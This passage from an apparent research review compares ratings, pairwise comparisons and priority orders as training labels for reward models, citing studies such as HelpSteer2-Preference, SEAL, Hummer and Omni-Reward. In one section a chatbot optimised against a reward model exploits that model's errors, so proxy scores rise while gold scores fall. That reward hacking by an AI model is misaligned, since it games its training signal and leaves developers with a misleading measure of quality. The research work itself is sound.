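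It is doubtful how much of this is due to the priority order. The improved answer is better than the others on both criteria, so it would win its pairs under any positive weights. Conflicts can arise only between the other answers, and the training loss gives many of those pairs little weight. Each pair's weight depends on

$$\Delta = \left| (a + b) - (a' + b') \right|,$$

where *a* and *b* are the winner's scores on the first and second criterion, and *a′* and *b′* are the loser's. In a conflict pair the two gaps partly cancel. A beats B under a strict order, but their totals are 6 and 7, so Δ is only 1. An answer with 5 on both criteria against one with 3 on both gives a Δ of 4. If a two-point lead on truthfulness meets a two-point deficit on helpfulness, Δ is zero and the model learns nothing from the pair. The method thus learns most from pairs that need no priority order.

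### Scores on different scales

Adding scores from two reward models makes sense only if a point means something comparable in each. With the Bradley–Terry loss, the gap between two answers' scores depends on how consistently annotators choose between them. Suppose 90% of annotators agree on which of two answers is more helpful, but only 60% agree on which is more truthful. The best-fitting gaps are ln 9, or 2.2 points, for helpfulness and ln 1.5, or 0.4 points, for truthfulness. In a sum with equal weights, helpfulness would count more than five times as much as truthfulness, simply because helpfulness was easier to judge.

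A common remedy is to divide the scores on each criterion by their standard deviation. Gaebler and colleagues did something similar when they scaled their changes to the weights by the spread of the original rewards. But the spread depends on which answers are in the sample. If nearly all of them are truthful, the truthfulness scores have a small standard deviation, and dividing by it turns trivial differences in truthfulness into large ones.

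Unlike with sums, doubling every helpfulness score doesn't change a ranking based on products, but adding a constant to each of those scores can. For example, if the rescaled helpfulness scores ran from 0.5 to 1 instead of 0 to 1, the products for A, B and C would be 0.5, 0.5625 and 0.5, and B would win instead of C. Bradley–Terry scores have no fixed zero, so developers have to convert them to a meaningful scale before multiplying them.

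### Who chooses the numbers

Every rule for combining labels involves a choice about values, though it may not be obvious where. OpenAI multiplies the scores, so its formula has no weights, but someone still has to decide which answers get zero for safety. Yuan and colleagues report that OpenAI changed its policy on illicit behaviour along with its training method. The old policy ruled out requests for advice or instructions on wrongdoing. The new one rules out answers that would make harm materially easier, so the chatbot may give a broad overview of how car thieves work. This changes which answers score highest, even though the formula stays the same.

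Researchers also choose weights when they compare methods. Huang and colleagues compared *SPA* with Self-Criticism, an earlier method in which a model evaluates and improves its own answers. *SPA* was more harmless (9.90 against 9.65) and Self-Criticism was more helpful (7.68 against 7.14), so the two methods form a conflict pair. The researchers combined the scores with harmlessness counting 5, 10 or 20 times as much as helpfulness, and *SPA* scored higher each time. With equal weights, Self-Criticism would have scored higher, 8.67 to 8.52.

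## What reward models trained on each format learn

Reward models trained on two label formats may differ less than the labels themselves do, or may learn to reward something nobody intended. Several experiments have compared reward models trained on different formats.

### Ratings and comparisons of the same answers

In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) tested whether ratings and comparisons of the same answers give the same winners. The language model Alpaca-7B wrote five answers to each of about 5,200 instructions. GPT-3.5-Turbo then rated 24,600 answers from 1 to 7, one at a time, and compared 46,500 pairs. The researchers showed it each pair in both orders and recorded a tie if its choice changed. Crowdworkers labelled a sample of 500 pairs, with four labels per item. Thirteen workers gave ratings and another 13 made comparisons.

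Both formats asked for one judgement of quality that took accuracy, coherence and harmlessness into account. The study therefore compares two ways of recording an overall judgement, and it doesn't test separate ratings. After converting the ratings into winners, the researchers found:

| Result for a pair | People | GPT-3.5-Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings tie | 40.8% | 57.4% |
| Comparisons tie | 30.9% | 47.1% |
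| Both formats give the same result | 40.6% | 42.0% |
| One format ties, the other names a winner | 45.0% | 49.1% |
| The formats name opposite winners | 14.2% | 8.9% |

The formats disagreed on nearly 60% of pairs, mostly because one produced a tie and the other didn't. Even allowing for that, agreement was low. Given how often each format produced each result, chance alone would produce agreement on about 33% of pairs for people and 38% for GPT-3.5-Turbo. When neither format produced a tie, the winners differed about a third of the time for people and slightly more often for GPT-3.5-Turbo.

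Some of the human disagreement probably arises because different workers used each format. When Dsouza and Kovatchev had the same annotators use both formats, the verdicts matched 60% of the time. Differences between workers can't explain the disagreement in GPT-3.5-Turbo's labels, since the same model gave both kinds. In a smaller check, GPT-4's labels also conflicted on half the pairs.

Seeing two answers side by side may matter more than whether the label is a number or a choice. Bansal and colleagues also collected ratings with both answers in a pair shown together. On 58% of 500 pairs, the winner was different from when the answers were rated one at a time.

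The annotation format can change which criterion counts. In one example, the instruction asked for a fill-in-the-blank question using the word "peeling" and following a long list of rules. Annotators who rated the answers gave a 4 to one that followed some of the rules and a 2 to a longer one that broke nearly all of them. But two of the three annotators who compared the answers chose the longer one, and one of those two called the other answer boring. In another case the researchers describe, annotators who rated the answers favoured the denser one, while those who compared them favoured the more accurate one, so these examples don't show which criterion each format favours in general.

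### The evaluation format can pick the winner

Bansal and colleagues then trained reward models on the GPT-3.5-Turbo labels, using regression for the ratings and the Bradley–Terry loss for the comparisons that had a winner. Alpaca generated 64 answers to each of 553 new instructions. For each instruction, judges compared the answer that each reward model scored highest with an answer from DaVinci-003, an older OpenAI model.

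When crowdworkers compared answers, a random Alpaca answer won 33.9% of the time, the ratings-trained model's picks won 39.2%, and the comparison-trained model's picks won 45.1%. When crowdworkers rated answers instead, the ratings-trained model's picks gained 5.0 points over a random answer, and the comparison-trained model's picks gained 4.3. With 553 instructions, this 0.7-point difference is too small to mean much.

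The reversal was clearer in a follow-up with a smaller reward model, RoBERTa-Large, and GPT-3.5-Turbo as the judge:

| Training labels | Wins when judged by comparison | Wins when judged by rating |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons, Bradley–Terry loss | 47.3% | 42.0% |
| Ratings, regression loss | 43.9% | 47.7% |
| Winners computed from ratings, Bradley–Terry loss | 45.0% | 46.0% |

Each model did best when evaluated in the format used to collect its training labels. The first and last rows use the same loss, so the choice of loss can't fully explain the reversal. But GPT-3.5-Turbo both labelled the training data and judged the results, so a reward model could do well just by learning how GPT-3.5-Turbo labels in one format. With human judges, the only clear advantage was for training on comparisons when evaluation was also by comparison. Still, a team that evaluates its chatbots only by comparison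 could wrongly conclude that comparisons make better training data.

### Ratings first, then a preference

Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, used the same annotators and the same answers for both formats. For HelpSteer2, the annotators rated two answers to each prompt on five attributes. They then chose the better answer and marked it as slightly better, better or much better. They could not declare a tie, but they could reject both answers.

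Annotators made this choice using a written priority order that put following instructions first, then correctness, formatting and clarity. They could use "slightly better" only if the answers did not differ in the first two criteria, and were to use "much better" if one answer was correct and the other was not. The strength of a preference therefore gives some information about which criterion decided it, which a label naming only the winner does not. This information is incomplete, because annotators could also use "much better" for a large difference in formatting.

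The strength of these preferences correlated at 0.90 with the gap in helpfulness ratings. The order of the tasks probably accounts for some of this, since an annotator who has just given two answers a 4 and a 2 is unlikely to prefer the second. The preferences still added detail, because the combined preference favored one answer in 45.5% of the pairs with equal helpfulness scores.

The researchers trained versions of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct on the different labels and tested them on RewardBench, a set of about 3,000 pairs with a known better answer:

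| Training | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Ratings on five attributes, regression | 92.4 |
| Helpfulness ratings only, regression | 93.0 |
| Preferences, plain Bradley–Terry | 91.5 |
| Preferences, Bradley–Terry weighted by strength | 92.7 |
| Helpfulness ratings, then weighted preferences | 93.7 |
| Helpfulness ratings, then winners computed from the ratings | 92.9 |

The weighted loss multiplies the usual one by the strength *m*, which is 1, 2 or 3:

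$$\mathcal{L} = -m \log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big).$$

Multiplying the loss on a "much better" pair by three has the same effect as showing the model that pair three times. Llama 2's method instead subtracted a margin from the score difference inside the logistic function. With a margin of 3, a model that correctly scores the chosen answer one point higher has a loss of 2.13, compared with 0.94 under the weighted loss. Models trained with the margin scored no better than those trained with the plain Bradley–Terry loss.

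Ratings and comparisons thus did about equally well once the loss used the strength of the preference, and training on both did slightly better. The last row suggests that the preferences added information the ratings lacked, because a second stage of training on winners computed from the ratings gave no improvement. With one further adjustment, the combined model reached 94.1 and led more than 140 models on 1 October 2024.

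Differences of less than a point need caution because Wang and colleagues used RewardBench scores both to choose among saved versions of each model and to tune the weights of the five attributes. Even with this tuning, using all five attributes did not beat using helpfulness alone. That is weaker evidence against separate ratings than it seems, because RewardBench has one fixed winner per pair and so doesn't measure the benefit of being able to change the weights later. The helpfulness and correctness ratings in HelpSteer2 also measured almost the same thing.

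The researchers also used the labels to train chatbots directly. Chatbots trained on preferences collected directly scored higher than those trained on winners computed from ratings, with 40.4 against 32.6 on AlpacaEval and 52.8 against 47.7 on Arena Hard. On MT-Bench the scores were nearly the same, at 8.61 and 8.66 out of 10. The judge in the first two tests compares answers, while the judge in MT-Bench rates them one at a time. The results are consistent with comparison tests favouring models trained on comparisons, as in the experiments of Bansal and colleagues, but the benchmarks also differ in their prompts and scales.

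### Learning from both at once

GopherCite's reward model learned from two kinds of label, while WebGPT's gained no significant accuracy from a second kind. Zhang and colleagues offer a theory of why joint training should help. Their network turns an answer into a list of internal features, and two small layers read the same features. One layer produces an overall score *r_s*, trained on comparisons, and the other predicts a rating for each attribute. The total loss is simply the sum

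$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{BT}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{reg}}.$$

The comparisons and ratings may come from different prompts, so developers can combine a large set of pairs with a small set of ratings.

Their first theorem says that a high overall score guarantees a minimum average rating:

$$\bar r_m(x,y) \ge c\, r_s(x,y) - \varepsilon,$$

where *r̄_m* is the average of the predicted ratings, and *c* and *ε* are constants that depend on the data. The proof assumes that ratings and overall preferences go together on the whole. That is plausible for most data, but it is least helpful for conflict pairs, because an average hides how the points are distributed. In the painkiller example, C has the highest average, 4 out of 5, despite its dangerous tip. A guaranteed minimum on the average therefore does not protect truthfulness.

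According to the second theorem, joint training reduces the expected squared error of both layers, given enough data. Roughly, each dataset helps estimate the shared features, so the labels for one layer also improve the other.

The experiments mostly support this. With a 7B Mistral model, 40,000 comparisons and the HelpSteer2 ratings, joint training raised the rating layer's RewardBench score from 66.0 to 79.9. With a smaller Gemma model, it raised the overall layer's score from 64.2 to 71.0. But with a larger set of AI-generated ratings, the Mistral rating layer's score on difficult chat pairs fell from 65.1 to 61.0. The paper also reports that a 7B model trained on the HelpSteer2 ratings and 40,000 comparisons scored 89.0, while a 70B model trained on the ratings without those comparisons scored 88.8.

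Zhang and colleagues also optimised chatbots against these reward models and checked the answers with a separate "gold" model. In the tests with Gemma, the Bradley–Terry model's scores kept rising while the gold scores eventually fell, a sign that the chatbot was exploiting the reward model's errors. With joint training, both scores rose. Averaging two separately trained models did worse than the Bradley–Terry model alone in one test, because the rating model was too weak. However, the gold model was also trained on pairwise preferences. The results show that joint training makes an overall score harder to exploit, but they don't show how the chatbot trades truthfulness against helpfulness.

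### What a finished reward model rewards

Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, looked for such trade-offs in a reward model that others had already trained. They used an open model from OpenAssistant and Anthropic's 160,800 pairs on helpfulness and harmlessness, and they also had a version of the model from before it learned from those pairs. GPT-4 Turbo marked every text for 19 features, including helpfulness, harmlessness and eloquence. The researchers then fitted

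$$r = \alpha + \sum_k \beta_k f_k + \text{error},$$

where *f_k* is 1 if the text has feature *k* and 0 otherwise, and α is a separate baseline for each prompt. The coefficient *β_k*, which they call a "feature imprint", estimates how many points the feature adds when the others stay the same.

Training on Anthropic's pairs raised the imprint of harmlessness from −0.85 to 2.09 and reduced that of eloquence from 1.40 to 0.81. By these estimates, eloquence makes up for less than half of what an answer loses by being harmful. But the formula is a weighted sum, so fitting it would produce weights even if the model followed a strict priority order or a threshold. To learn which rule the model follows, one would have to test it on conflict pairs with gaps of different sizes.

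The trained model scored 26% of the pairs against the human label, although it had trained on this dataset:

| Before training on the pairs | After training | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Matches the human label | Matches | 48% |
| Contradicts it | Matches | 26% |
| Contradicts it | Contradicts | 18% |
| Matches | Contradicts | 8% |

The reward model contradicted about a quarter of the human labels, but many of those labels may be mistakes or may reflect qualities other than helpfulness and harmlessness. GPT-4 Turbo rated the two responses equal on both criteria in 73% of those pairs. Where it chose one response, it agreed with the human label on 86% of the pairs where the reward model matched the label both times, but on only 34% of the pairs where the reward model contradicted the label both times. The reward model is also small, with 435 million parameters, and a larger one might fit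 the labels more closely.

Tone also affected the reward scores, although no instruction had asked for this. The researchers had a language model rewrite 1% of the pairs in a different style. Among pairs whose helpfulness and harmlessness marks stayed the same, the share scored in line with the human label fell from 74% to 71%. A reversal was more likely when the rewrite made the rejected answer's tone more positive or the chosen answer's tone less positive.

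### Competition inside a dataset

Developers who want more of one criterion could train a finished reward model further on labels for that criterion alone. Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Hummer*, measure how much this harms the others. They first train a reward model on all *n* criteria and record its accuracy *u_s* on each criterion *s*. They then train a copy further on criterion *i* alone and record the new accuracies *u′_{i,s}*. Their conflict score averages the squared losses on the other criteria:

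$$\text{ADC} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{s \ne i} \min(0,\; u'_{i,s} - u_s)^2.$$

The score was 85 for Anthropic's data and 67 for UltraFeedback, a dataset with AI ratings on four criteria. The square roots of these scores give a typical loss of eight or nine percentage points. On jailbreak prompts, training the Anthropic-based model further on helpfulness alone made it prefer harmful answers 6.2 points more often, while harmlessness training made it do so 22.5 points less often.

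Wu and colleagues then built a dataset called Hummer. Its score was 14, or 11 when training also balanced how often each criterion appeared. GPT-4 proposed 37 criteria for 400 pairs and reduced them to six: accuracy, conciseness, depth, empathy, tone and specificity. GPT-4 then scored the answers in UltraFeedback on all six, and the researchers assigned each pair to the criterion on which its two answers' scores differed most.

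This lowers the measured conflict, but it also applies an unstated rule that the criterion with the largest gap decides each conflict. All three painkiller pairs have a larger gap in helpfulness than in truthfulness, so all three would count as helpfulness pairs, with C as the best answer. The data would not show that C is less truthful. Hummer's list also omits harmlessness, the criterion best known for conflicting with helpfulness. A low score can therefore mean either that the criteria agree or that the labelling method has hidden their conflicts.

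### Simple instructions for AI annotators

One study is easy to mistake for evidence against detailed guidelines. He, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AIR*, had Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct score answers from 0 to 9 under six different prompts. They turned the scores into pairs, trained a chatbot on each set by direct preference optimisation and averaged the results over five benchmarks:

| Prompt for the AI annotator | Average result |
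|---|---|
| Score one answer | 43.5 |
| Score two answers together | 41.5 |
| Two answers, with reasons | 41.8 |
| Two answers, with a general scoring guide | 41.3 |
| Two answers, with the guide and reasons | 41.2 |
| Two answers, with reasons and a checklist written for each question | 40.3 |
| No preference training | 34.0 |

The simplest prompt gave the best result, but most of its lead came from showing the annotator one answer instead of two. The general guide, which described levels such as "strong" and "adequate" but not how to weigh criteria, made almost no difference. The checklist lowered the result by 0.9 points, but a much smaller language model had written its questions, and the annotator was told to base its score partly on the number of yes answers. No prompt combined a single answer with guidelines.

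The annotators were language models and always gave overall scores, so the experiment doesn't show that human annotators should work without a priority order. A language model may already have learned a standard in training that people would need in writing.

The study also gives a reason not to rely on RewardBench alone. A chatbot trained on labels from Llama, which scored 84.0 on the benchmark, did 1.4 points better on average than one trained on labels from a specialised reward model that scored 94.3. Ratings also helped in choosing which pairs to train on. He and colleagues got better results from pairs in which both answers scored at least 8, and from pairs with a gap of two or three points. They could not have selected pairs in either way from comparisons alone.

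### Giving the reward model the criterion

A reward model does not have to learn one fixed trade-off if it receives the criterion along with the prompt and the answer. *Omni-Reward* (Jin, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) uses a score of the form *r(c, x, y)*, where *c* is a written preference, *x* is the prompt and *y* is the answer. In the painkiller example, the model should score A highest when *c* is "choose the most accurate answer" and C highest when *c* is "choose the most complete answer". The two labels no longer contradict each other, because the input includes the criterion behind each one.

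The model covers text, images, video and audio. It was trained with the Bradley–Terry loss on 248,000 ordinary preference pairs and 69,000 pairs with a written criterion. For each pair with a criterion, GPT-4o read two existing answers and wrote a criterion that would favour one of them, and three other language models checked the result.

Three doctoral students created a test set by writing criteria and labelling pairs by hand. After they discarded invalid criteria and conflicting labels, 3,725 pairs remained. The model chose correctly in 73.7% of cases without ties and 65.4% when a tie was a possible answer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a general-purpose model from 2024, scored 66.5% with ties allowed, so following a written criterion was difficult even for the best models in that test.

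Developers could put a whole priority order into *c*, such as "prefer the more truthful answer unless the other is much more helpful and the error is harmless", and change it later without new labels. But each training criterion only had to favour one answer of a pair, so the model may not have learned to weigh one criterion against another. It could also misjudge the answers and then apply the rule correctly to those misjudgements, like the AI annotators tested by Pan and colleagues. Someone must still write *c*, and with *c* fixed the model can't represent cyclic preferences.

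### The missing comparison

No published experiment appears to keep the annotators and answers fixed and vary only whether people apply a priority order or rate each criterion. *HelpSteer2-Preference* comes closest, since the same people rated the answers and applied a priority order. But they always rated first, the rated attributes differed from the criteria in the priority order, and Wang and colleagues did not test the models on pairs of answers where the criteria conflict. *Safe RLHF* compared separate judgements with a combined preference but had no group that applied a priority order.

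A direct test could use one pool of annotators and one set of answers, with formats assigned to batches at random so that nobody labels the same pair twice. In one format, annotators would choose a winner by putting truthfulness before helpfulness. In a second, they would rate both criteria, and developers would apply the same priority by formula to determine the winner. Developers would then train the same base model with the same loss on each set of winners, so the only difference would be who applied the priority. A third format could ask for an overall preference.

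Experts would need to find conflict pairs in advance, with gaps of different sizes. With about 1,100 conflict pairs per format, a standard test could distinguish 80% agreement with the experts from 75%. If conflicts make up 15–20% of ordinary data, as Buyl and colleagues found in safety datasets, a random sample would need at least 5,500 pairs to include that many.

Each format should get the same number of paid annotation hours. If rating takes twice as long, that format produces half as many labels, and its reward model should be trained on the smaller dataset. A second analysis with equal numbers of pairs would show whether any difference came from label quality or quantity.

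The experiment should then test the trained reward models on new conflict pairs, especially those where one answer is slightly more truthful but much less helpful. It should also test chatbots trained with each reward model. Experts who don't know which chatbot wrote an answer could judge truthfulness and helpfulness separately, using both ratings and comparisons in case either format favours one of the chatbots. The experiment should also record how much work it takes to reverse the priority order, which requires new labels only if annotators applied the order themselves.
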